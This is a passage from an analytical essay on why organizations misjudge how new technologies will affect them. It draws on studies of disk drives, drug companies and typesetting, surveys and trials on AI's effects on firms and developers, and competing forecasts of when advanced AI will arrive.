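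Igami estimated that adoption cost established makers less than half as much as it cost newcomers, so greater difficulty does not explain why established makers were slow. When he assumed equal costs for both groups, the gap in adoption widened to 51.7 points. He also notes that a newcomer could recover most of its money by selling out, so newcomers may still have been better at the innovation itself.

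The model assumes that every company foresaw demand and production costs perfectly, so its established makers delay only because waiting is more profitable. Their yearly chance of adopting the new drives peaks at 37 percent just before the market takes off, then drops to 1 percent. By then about a dozen companies were making the drives and another could not expect to earn back its costs, so a maker that had not yet adopted was right to give up.

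The same assumption probably makes cannibalization look more important than it was. If some makers were late because they wrongly thought small drives would never suit desktop computers, the model must attribute their delay to something else. Igami acknowledges that companies may have had different beliefs about how profitable the new drives would be, but says he lacked the data to study them.

### Old assets that kept their value

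A late company can survive if customers still need something else it owns. Tripsas's *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997) used statistics and company histories to follow the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. New technology repeatedly made the established makers' technical skills obsolete, but specialized complementary assets protected them. A printer who has built a business around one maker's typefaces, for example, has a reason to buy the next machine from the same maker. Tripsas concluded that looking only at the companies' investment, or only at their technical skills, would have led to misleading conclusions about who would win.

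Roy, Lampert and Stoyneva (2018), in *When dinosaurs fly*, found something similar among makers of image sensors, the chips that capture the picture in a digital camera. CMOS sensors replaced the older CCD type, yet CCD makers such as Sony and Sharp switched successfully. The companies that managed this already had related technologies and in-house divisions that used the sensors and could tell the engineers what they needed.

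Each study covers one industry and identifies the valuable assets after the outcome was known. A typesetting company in 1950 would have had to guess which of its assets customers would still want, and a wrong guess would have been a local misjudgment.

### Drug companies and gene therapy

*Decoding the Adaptability–Rigidity Puzzle* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2015) compares two technologies that reached the 50 largest drug companies at about the same time. It follows the companies from 1989 to 2008 as they took up monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins that attack a specific target in the body, and gene therapy, which inserts corrected genetic material into a patient's cells. Both technologies required biology that chemistry-based drug companies did not know, as well as the clinical trials, sales staff and relationships with doctors that they already had.

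The two technologies differed in how they made money. Patients take antibody drugs for years, much like ordinary pills, and the best-selling Humira cost about $20,000 to $30,000 per patient per year. Gene therapy is usually given once or a few times to a small number of patients, and nobody knew how to price it. A single hemophilia injection could threaten the $6.5 billion annual market for the drugs patients take regularly.

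Kapoor and Klueter recorded, for each company in each year, whether it began a new preclinical trial, the first stage of developing a drug. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies could not affect the result. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of starting a trial.

| Source of the research in the previous three years | Antibodies | Gene therapy |
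|---|---|---|
| One more patent from the company's own laboratories | Up 6% | No clear effect |
| One more research contract with an outside group | Up 62% | No clear effect |
| One more research alliance, with shared decisions | Up 69% | Up 86% |
| One more acquisition of a specialist company | Up 56% (weak evidence) | Up 125% |

A company with a 22 percent chance of starting a gene therapy trial, the average for the sample, would have about a 34 percent chance with one more alliance. With one more research contract, its chance would hardly change.

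Kapoor and Klueter's explanation is that a company's own managers decide what to do with in-house and contract research, and they judged gene therapy by the standards of the old business. In an alliance, an outside partner with a strong interest in the product shares the decision. After an acquisition, the buyer usually left the start-up's scientists with some independence. They found that in 84 percent of acquisitions, the scientists were still publishing under the start-up's name at least three years later. This arrangement resembles Clark Gilbert's advice to newspapers to run their websites as separate units.

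Alternatively, companies may have formed alliances and bought start-ups because they were already committed to gene therapy. Holding back was also not necessarily a mistake. Gene therapy suffered setbacks in clinical trials, and the company that brought Glybera, an early treatment, to market struggled to price it. Managers who doubted that gene therapy would be profitable may have been right about their own companies.

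Kapoor and Klueter also measured attention by counting words such as "gene", "cloning" and "antisense" in letters to shareholders, and found no clear link between these counts and starting trials in either technology. This seems to conflict with the earlier study of 15 drug companies by Kaplan and colleagues, but both could be right. Attention may differ mainly between companies, and Kapoor and Klueter compared each company with itself, which removes those differences. The word count was also a weak measure, averaging less than one per letter. Attention might lead a company to begin research but have little influence on what it does with the results.

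### Ranking the predictors

The ranking below reflects how well each trait predicts a slow or failed response. None of these researchers tested whether a trait predicts that an organization will misjudge how a trend will affect it.

| Rank | Predictor | Main evidence from many organizations | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old profits that the new product would displace | Igami; Kapoor and Klueter | Delay |
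| 2 | Control of complementary assets | Tripsas; Roy and colleagues | Survival |
| 3 | Leaders' attention | Kaplan; Eggers and Kaplan; Eklund and colleagues | Speed of response |
| 4 | Distance between old and new skills | Mixed | Delay, for some technologies |
| 5 | A slow first appearance | Little | Mostly untested |
| 6 | Past success | Little | Nothing clear |

The top predictor is the profit that a new product would displace, although it is often described as the profit margin of the old business. Disk drive makers had very thin margins, and cannibalization still delayed them. A company can also earn a high margin on a product that the new technology leaves alone. Displaced profit ranks first because Igami estimated the size of its effect, and Kapoor and Klueter found a similar pattern in an unrelated industry when they held the companies and the period constant.

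Complementary assets are nearly as good a predictor. The evidence for them is less exact, but it comes from outcomes, which are what a local forecast tries to predict. A company with strong assets may even be able to respond late without serious harm, as the typesetting makers could. These assets don't explain every difference, though, since the drug companies had the same ones for both antibodies and gene therapy.

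Studies in three industries have linked leaders' attention to a faster response, but the doubts about word counts apply to this link, and it disappeared among the 50 drug companies. If beliefs and incentives are as entangled as Henderson and Kaplan argue, a chief executive who writes mostly about the old business may just be writing about what makes money.

Lacking the skills for a new technology matters less than people often assume. Antibodies and gene therapy both required new biology, but in-house research led to trials only for antibodies. Drug companies that concentrated on chemistry were less likely to start gene therapy trials, but that focus had no clear effect on antibody trials. So a lack of skills may do the most harm when the new business also earns money in an unfamiliar way.

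A technology that is slow to appear may mislead managers by giving them years of evidence that nothing is happening. The study of chip-making machines did not test this, because it did not score individual companies' forecasts. A slow start can also be a rival's choice. In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, a newcomer chooses when to enter, and its timing can cause the established company to postpone its own switch or never make it. But Birkinshaw argues that technologies that mainly affect how companies make a product unfold slowly and predictably, with established companies following similar strategies.

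Past success ranks last among the predictors, though it is a popular explanation. It is hard to separate from size and from the profits of the old business, and every famous failure was once successful because a company has to be well known before its failure can become famous. Drug companies with a higher return on assets were not clearly more or less likely to start trials in either technology. The study of American store managers who forecast their own ranks also gives little support to this explanation, since managers who had done less well had the most flattering memories of their past performance.

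### A slow response is not a wrong forecast

Carter (2020) reviewed this literature in *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation* and found that most researchers link a company's traits before the change to results many years later, such as its profits or survival. They rarely examine the decisions in between, including what managers expected the technology to do and how well they thought their company would fare. Only a small minority study managers' thinking.

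A company can forecast a technology's effect accurately and still respond late, or respond quickly on a wrong forecast. The disk drive makers in Igami's model forecast perfectly and were late. General Motors moved fast and spent heavily on robots, but was wrong about what they would do for it. Suppose that 100 companies all correctly foresee what a new technology will do to them, and only the 40 with the most to lose wait, because waiting is profitable. Displaced profit would then perfectly predict a late response, although none of the 100 misjudged the technology's effect.

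Kapoor and Wilde (2023), in *Peering into a crystal ball*, measured forecasts directly by running forecasting tournaments on electric and self-driving cars from 2016 to 2019. The people who forecast best revised their beliefs by about as much as the new information justified. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't should raise the estimate to 46 percent. Forecasters who didn't revise their beliefs or who overreacted did worse. Careful updating helped less when uncertainty was high. But the tournaments tested forecasts about trends in the car industry, so a participant could have predicted sales of electric cars very well and still have been wrong about his or her own employer.

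In a newer project, described in *Building Business Foresight Capabilities*, Kapoor and Mundet Ciriza plan forecasting tournaments with a multinational healthcare company, partly to learn how crowds, teams and AI language models can help it foresee opportunities and threats. This brings the method inside an organization, but studying a single company cannot show which traits make some organizations better forecasters than others.

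### A study that would measure the forecasts

A direct test would begin before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers would recruit companies from several industries that face the same technology, including small and healthy ones. They would ask each company for a trend forecast, such as the new product's share of industry sales in three, five and ten years, and for local forecasts of its own sales, profit margin and staff. To catch channel errors, they would also ask where each company expected its gains and losses to come from. They would measure the six predictors at the start, so that hindsight could not bias the measurements.

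The most useful questions would be conditional. Researchers would ask a film company what it will earn in ten years if digital cameras take 20, 50 or 80 percent of the market. Ten years later, they would score the answer for the market share closest to the actual one. This would separate the company's forecast of how the trend will affect it from its forecast of the trend itself, because even a company that misjudged the trend will have answered for a share close to the actual one.

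The answers would have to be confidential, and paying people for accuracy would help. The researchers should question the head of the old business, the head of the new one and the finance chief separately. If only the head of the old business is too hopeful, incentives are the likely cause. If all three make the same mistake, the cause is probably a shared belief or an outcome nobody could have predicted.

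Researchers could detect some of the error without waiting for the outcome. Suppose six companies hold 90 percent of a market, and each forecasts its own share in ten years. If their forecasts add up to 130 percent, the companies are overconfident as a group by at least 30 points. The researchers would not know which companies were wrong, and this check doesn't work for profit margins, which have no fixed total.

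Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that half of the companies with a lot of profit at stake misjudge themselves, compared with 30 percent of the others. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 93 companies in each group, or 186 in total. The studies above covered 50 drug companies, 70 utilities and 71 communications companies. Because companies in the same industry tend to be wrong together, the study would need even more than 186. The cost and the ten-year wait probably explain why researchers have relied on letters to shareholders.

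### What an organization can see about itself in advance

Displaced profit is the easiest of the strong predictors to check, because the figures are in the organization's own accounts. The organization should look at profit rather than sales, because a product that brings in 40 percent of sales may bring in 80 percent of profit. The profit share shows how much it has at stake in a comfortable forecast. A public body can do the same with the revenue that covers its fixed costs, which for the Postal Service came from letters.

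Next, an organization needs to find out whether customers are adding the new product or replacing the old one with it. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) describes a model that estimates this from total sales figures. The model distinguishes people who use both technologies from those who switch, and from "leapfroggers", who go straight to the new one. The paper advises managers not to underestimate cannibalization, especially when switchers outnumber people who use both. An organization can also ask its customers, but it would have to repeat the question every year or so because the answers can change as the new product improves.

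Complementary assets are harder to judge from inside an organization because managers know what they paid for an asset and tend to assume it is worth having. A better test is whether a newcomer could serve the same customers without it. If newcomers already do, the asset is losing its value, no matter how much the old business still depends on it.

Anyone can count the words in a chief executive's letters and calls. A company whose chief executive mentions the new technology often but talks mostly about the old one resembles the utilities that were slow to change. The count loses its value once leaders know about it, since they can easily add a few paragraphs on the new technology. It is more useful to know who can stop a new project. If the managers of the old business can do so alone, the organization is in the same position as the drug companies whose own gene therapy research seldom led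 to trials.

An organization can list the skills it lacks by comparing its staff with the newcomers' staff. It can hardly tell in advance whether a technology that starts slowly will take over, because in the early years such a technology can look just like one that never will. X-ray machines for making chips stayed at that early stage until the industry gave up on them.

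## What firms and workers have forecast about AI for themselves

Every August since 2024, the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, has asked local businesses what they have done because of AI in the past six months and what they expect to do in the next six. Historians of digital photography have no similar record, because hardly any film companies left a dated forecast of how the technology would affect them.

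### What New York firms expected and what they reported

In the first of three New York Fed publications, *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), 12 percent of the service firms that planned to use AI expected to lay off workers because of it. A year later, *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) found that 1 percent of AI-using service firms had recently done so and that 13 percent expected to within six months. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) put the share reporting layoffs at 4 percent. The table's first row is a share of all service firms, and the other rows are shares of those using AI or planning to.

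| Service firms | Expected in 2024 | Reported in 2025 | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |
| Laid off workers because of AI | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | Not asked | 12% | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | 53% | Just over a third | Nearly half | Just over a third |

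Twice in a row, firms expected far more layoffs than they later reported. They also underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI, although their overall forecast in 2024 was about right. That year they expected use to rise by 7 percentage points in six months, and it rose by 15 in a year. In 2025 they expected a rise of 4 points in six months, and use rose by 21 in a year. Manufacturers expected no increase in 2024, but their use rose from 16 to 26 percent, and a year later it reached 51 percent.

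But the forecasts and the results cover different months. Firms surveyed in August 2025 predicted what they would do up to February 2026, while firms surveyed in August 2026 reported only what they had done since February. A firm that laid people off in November, as it had predicted, could truthfully answer no when asked about layoffs the following August.

The firms that answered may also differ from year to year, and many AI users in 2026 had only just started. Measuring layoffs as a share of all service firms reduces the second problem. If 13 percent of the 44 percent planning to use AI expected layoffs, that is 5.7 percent of all service firms. The 4 percent of the 61 percent using AI that reported layoffs is 2.4 percent of all service firms. The forecast was then a little over twice the actual figure, instead of more than three times. The layoff figures also vary widely (10 percent of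 AI-using service firms reported layoffs in 2024, before the drop to 1 percent), so a few firms may change them considerably.

Even so, the dates probably don't fully explain an error this large. Many firms had adopted AI, but they weren't using it much. At the typical service firm using AI in 2026, only 17 percent of workers used it, and three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest. When so few workers use AI, a firm has few jobs to cut because of it.

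### The next three years, according to executives and employees

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment in the past three years, and about as many saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut jobs by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The forecast productivity gain is nearly five times the 0.29 percent they reported for the past three years.

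Most executives forecast no effect from AI, with 63 percent expecting none on jobs and 60 percent none on productivity. The questionnaire also could not record the size of a large effect. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted "more than 5 percent" as 7.5 percent, so a firm planning to halve its staff was recorded as cutting 7.5 percent. Eight percent of firms expected their staff to fall by more than 5 percent. If those firms expected an average fall of 20 percent, the overall forecast would be a fall of 1.7 percent instead of 0.7.

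Yotzov and colleagues trust the executives partly because the executives had a good record of forecasting their own sales and staff numbers a year ahead. That record is useful but weaker than it sounds. The slopes in the charts are 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, so a firm that forecast 10 points more growth than another typically grew by about 5 points more. Firms that forecast more growth did tend to grow more, but the forecasts exaggerated the differences between firms by about a factor of two. The executives were also forecasting ordinary business, which they had done many times before.

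In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.8 percent over three years. By the following winter, they expected 1.4 percent. Those who expected cuts thought that about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people, and counts of dismissals would not include that share.

About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, while American executives expected it to fall by 1.2 percent. At a firm of 1,000 people, that would mean 5 more jobs or 12 fewer. The two samples don't come from the same firms, so part of the gap could reflect real differences between them. But each group also gave the answer that suited it, since a growing employer is good news for employees, and higher productivity with a smaller payroll is good news for executives, much as robots were for the chairman of General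 Motors.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) asked 734 finance executives in the United States similar questions near the end of 2025. They expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Large firms expected cuts, and small ones expected to grow slightly. A few weeks later, the consultancy KPMG polled 100 chief executives of large companies. Nine percent planned to cut jobs because of AI in 2026, and 55 percent expected it to make them hire more (Axios, *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 2026). The questions were worded differently, but it is odd that finance executives and chief executives at large companies disagree about whether AI will increase or reduce employment.

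Baslandze and colleagues also asked the finance executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and staff numbers, which allowed a second estimate of the same gain. For 2025, the second estimate was 0.6 percent. The gain that executives reported directly was about three times as large, close to what their revenue and staff forecasts implied for 2026. The researchers think the revenue gains are delayed, as they were with earlier computers. Executives may instead be overestimating the gain, and the results for 2026 should help show which explanation is right.

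### Workers who see the effect elsewhere

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed 2,632 employed Americans around the start of 2026. Sixty-three percent agreed that AI was affecting the job market overall, but only 27 percent agreed that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and 47 percent disagreed.

This looks like comparative optimism, but the workers could also be right. If AI is affecting 27 of every 100 jobs, all 100 workers can correctly say that it is affecting the job market, while 73 correctly say that it isn't affecting their own jobs. The pollsters also asked about the present and did not mention harm. Executives and people in information and professional services were among the few groups more likely to agree than disagree that AI was affecting their own jobs, and some of them may have meant that it was helping. To detect comparative optimism, the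 pollsters would have to ask workers to compare their own risk of losing a job to AI with a typical worker's, much as Weinstein asked his students to compare their chances with their classmates'.

McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71 percent of American adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Their survey, for the Pew Research Center, did not cover people's own jobs. The employees in *Firm Data on AI* expected their own firms to add jobs over three years. Both groups could be right if the losses come after 2028, but that is less likely if the losses come sooner.

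Few workers report having lost a job to AI so far. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports the results of a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans, which Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 percent said they had landed a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, found the first figure surprisingly low. But the poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Workers also can't always tell why they lost a job.

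### Developers who expected to be faster

Surveys rely on what people say about themselves, which a randomized trial has shown can be unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, run by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use it.

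The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent, but it increased that time by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20 percent. Doing the work did not correct their forecast because they misjudged what had just happened, like the store managers who misremembered their sales ranks.

Wishful thinking about themselves can't fully explain the developers' error, because outsiders' forecasts were further off. Economists forecast a time saving of 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent. Earlier trials may have misled them, such as one in which developers who wrote a simple web server from scratch finished 56 percent faster with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such trials, concludes that AI tools can exceed expectations on well-defined tasks but in large existing projects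 can have drawbacks that even senior developers fail to anticipate. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects of this kind, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-examines the data and finds support for several figures: 19 percent more time per task, 24 percent more hours in total, or 34 percent without METR's adjustment for difficulty. With only 16 developers, a more cautious method gives a range from 0.2 percent faster to 42 percent slower, so AI might have made no difference. Even the fast end of that range is far from the 24 percent saving the developers expected.

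The result was also soon out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the returning developers were now 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them that way.

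The returning developers' original forecast of a 24 percent saving was wrong in direction when they made it, but it may have been roughly right within a year. In the terms used for Kodak, it looks like a timing error of several months. A company that bought AI tools in early 2025 based on its developers' forecasts would have been disappointed at first, but would soon have regretted cancelling them because of the trial.

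Workers' estimates of their own gains from AI have kept rising. Early in 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who said that AI made their work about twice as valuable. They put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times, though the first trial measured a slowdown in the same months, with different people and tasks. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could check public work from two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

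The latest measurements leave little doubt that AI now speeds up some skilled work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making an AI training program run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The study compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

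METR also spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

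### More code than finished software

A firm whose programmers work faster still has to forecast how much more it will produce. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling output per engineer within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers there, found that output nearly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month.

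The target was therefore about right in both size and date, which is rare among the cases here. But output barely changed when the chief set the goal, contrary to what the announcement implied. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they gained experience. Code reviewers had more work as a result. Each handled about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes the company reversed did not rise, so the lighter checking had not yet caused visible damage.

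This was also close to a best case. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and chose the measure itself, and people can raise a number they know their boss is watching. After stricter adjustments for other changes, AI use was associated with a rise of about 50 percent, not 100. The gains were mostly in newer code, with almost none in old code, which fits the slowdown METR measured in long-established projects.

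AI tools have increased coding activity much more than software releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent with agents that work alone. MIT's Sloan business school reports that these developers started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app stores, but no increase in total use.

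They blame the steps that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can hardly replace the other. A simplified formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a release needs code and human work, such as reviewing and deciding what to build, in equal measure:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26 percent. If the people doing the other work also became 2.8 times as productive, output would rise to 2.8 times its old level. A manager who forecasts releases from coding speed will therefore predict far too many until AI takes over the other steps too, and could then predict too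 few.

### Job cuts that firms reversed

Some firms have cut staff because of AI and then changed their minds. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said that calls were increasing. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant. It had forecast that software would take over calls and that it would then need fewer people, but the second forecast proved wrong within weeks.

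Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, overestimated how much customer service work AI could do well, but he was right that it could do a lot. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered the quality of service, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, and its workforce had shrunk mostly because it did not replace people who left.

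Cases like these don't show how often firms reverse AI job cuts. The bank's mistake became public because a union fought it. A firm that quietly rehires under a different job title gets no such publicity, and neither does a firm whose cuts worked. The New York Fed found in 2025 that some firms that had laid off workers or hired fewer because of AI had also hired new workers because of it, but the new hires may have been for different jobs.

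### Which errors dominate so far

| Forecast | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| New York service firms, 2025: 13% will lay off workers because of AI | 4% reported layoffs in 2026 | Size or timing: too much, too soon |
| New York service firms, 2025: 44% will use AI | 61% used it in 2026 | Timing: too late |
| Developers, early 2025: 24% less time | 19% more time | Direction, though possibly right within a year |
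| Software company, 2025: output doubles in a year | Nearly doubled in ten months | None in size; the cost fell on reviewers |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025: software removes the need for 45 jobs | The bank withdrew the cuts | Size |
| Executives, 2025–26: 0.7% fewer jobs in three years | Due by early 2029 | Not yet known |

Firms' forecasting errors about AI have mostly been about size and timing. Firms have generally adopted AI sooner than they expected, and it has affected their staffing less than they expected. Reorganizing work around a tool takes longer than starting to use it, as banks found with cash machines. Teller jobs eventually fell, so firms that expected layoffs too early may still be right that AI will reduce their staffing.

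The surveys also probably understate the damage, because they miss firms that AI has put out of business, and firms that hire fewer people may not notice that AI is the reason. Most of the results come from 2025 and early 2026, and METR's experiments suggest the tools have improved a great deal since.

Channel errors are missing from the table partly because nobody has looked for them. Yotzov and colleagues asked about jobs and productivity, and the New York Fed asked about adoption and staffing, but neither asked firms whether their customers might use AI instead of buying from them. Polaroid's managers could have correctly answered every question about their own use of digital technology and still missed that people would stop wanting prints.

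## What the record implies for institutions preparing for advanced AI

Universities, government agencies, school systems and AI companies are planning for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of skilled people, including AI research. The history of film, mail and robots seems to give them a reason to distrust their plans:

1. Institutions accept that AI will change a great deal.
2. Accepting a trend has not led organizations to sound forecasts of what it would do to them.
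3. AI is like the technologies in the earlier cases.
4. So institutions' plans for AI are probably wrong.

The first premise is true of many institutions, but it is vague. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned business leaders that AI would transform cyber attack and defense, adding that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Events could prove that forecast wrong, whereas almost any outcome would fit "AI will change a great deal". One institution may accept the vaguer claim and expect faster paperwork, while another accepts it and expects AI to replace its researchers. If AI then replaces the first institution's researchers, that institution missed the trend itself, and Kodak's history is of little use to it.

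The second premise is true but limited. Polaroid, the Postal Service and probably General Motors foresaw a trend and still misjudged their own future. These famous failures show that foreseeing a trend is not enough, but they don't show how often organizations that foresee one still fail, and most of Birkinshaw's 58 companies survived.

Whether an institution's plan is probably wrong depends on what counts as wrong. If a plan has an independent 80 percent chance of being right about each of four things, namely the direction, size and timing of a technology's effect and how that effect will reach the institution, it has only a 41 percent chance of being right about all four. So nearly any ambitious plan is probably wrong about something, and most institutions survive that. Errors as serious as Polaroid's are rarer, though nobody knows by how much.

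### The case that AI is much faster

Kodak had 27 years between its first digital camera and the year digital cameras outsold film cameras. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, expect a comparable change in AI within about a year. In November 2026 all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

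Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. From this they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They used several methods to estimate when the milestone would arrive. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff at AI companies say AI helps them gave mid-2028.

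The least convincing date is the earliest, February 2027, which came from the group's own computer model. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, which would have left fewer than 40 out of 1,000. The forecast relies on the futures that the model's makers had considered least likely, and they are still unsure why the model was wrong. The other methods avoid this problem but rely on some of the same evidence. If METR's estimate or the workers' reports are too high, several of the dates will be too early.

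The group's record contains errors in both directions.

| Date | What the group found or forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | One member's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Progress was closer to 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| August 2026 | The same member gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
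| November 2026 | All the members who wrote the update expected one in 2027 |

The first and third rows come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the second from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, and the model the group used in August underestimated it. So an institution can't correct these forecasts by a fixed factor, as a chip maker could with its industry's roadmaps. But the group publishes its errors, which few of the organizations in the earlier cases did.

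### The case that institutions will change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (not the Kapoor who studied Kodak and chip-making) accept much of this but still expect the effects to spread slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, and not as a separate species or an independent superintelligence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

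Narayanan has since stated more precisely what would change his mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine learning conference that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that future jobs would be radically different.

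Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. For them, the next question is how to make those trials faster. They criticize both people who treat today's institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

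The earlier cases, from cash machines to General Motors' robots, mostly support those who expect change inside organizations to be slow. But an institution's slowness protects it only from effects that depend on the institution itself. A student can quickly decide not to major in computing without waiting for a university to reorganize, and a hacker can quickly use AI to find a flaw without waiting for the agency that owns the computer. An institution can therefore be right that it will take ten years to absorb AI and still feel AI's effects next year, because other people have adopted it. This is the easiest way for institutions to misread the view that AI will bring change slowly, which is about society as a whole.

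The two camps disagree most about whether AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish long, messy tasks from those whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by leading AI agents. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't contradict this, because AI can speed up human researchers before it can replace them. The forecast for 2027, however, requires AI to replace them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, so the disagreement may not last long.

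Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover. A college or a hospital can do little about a pause, so the date when advanced AI arrives matters most to it.

### Is AI like the earlier technologies?

Kodak's 27 years and AI's one year are not a fair comparison. Kodak's period runs from a crude prototype to a mass market, while AI's ends when a capability exists in a laboratory. A closer match for that laboratory stage is the million-pixel sensor Kodak built in 1986, 16 years before customers switched. The gap will probably be shorter for AI, which has already reached most New York service firms.

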